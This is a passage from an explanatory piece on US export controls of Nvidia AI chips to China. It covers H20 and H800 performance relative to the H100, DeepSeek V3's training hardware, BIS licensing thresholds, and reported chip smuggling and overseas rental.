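The example shows that a company can train a good model on H20s, but not that better chips make little difference. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. American companies can also use the same efficient methods on better chips. Gupta and colleagues also note that Tencent used A100s for another model.

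The best support for the argument came a month later, when DeepSeek released V3. It had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until October 2023. As with the H20, BIS had set its thresholds too high, and the H800s it allowed were good enough to train a capable model.

However, the expense and trouble that Chinese buyers later went to suggest that weaker chips were not enough. Demand for smuggled chips rose after H20 sales stopped in April 2025, and DeepSeek itself reportedly turned to smuggled Blackwells. Other companies rented advanced chips in Malaysia and Thailand.

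The United States has also changed which weaker chips China may legally buy, as the Bureau of Industry and Security now considers licences for the H200. If H200 sales resume on a large scale, Chinese companies will have less reason to smuggle those chips, but will still have to smuggle or rent Blackwells.
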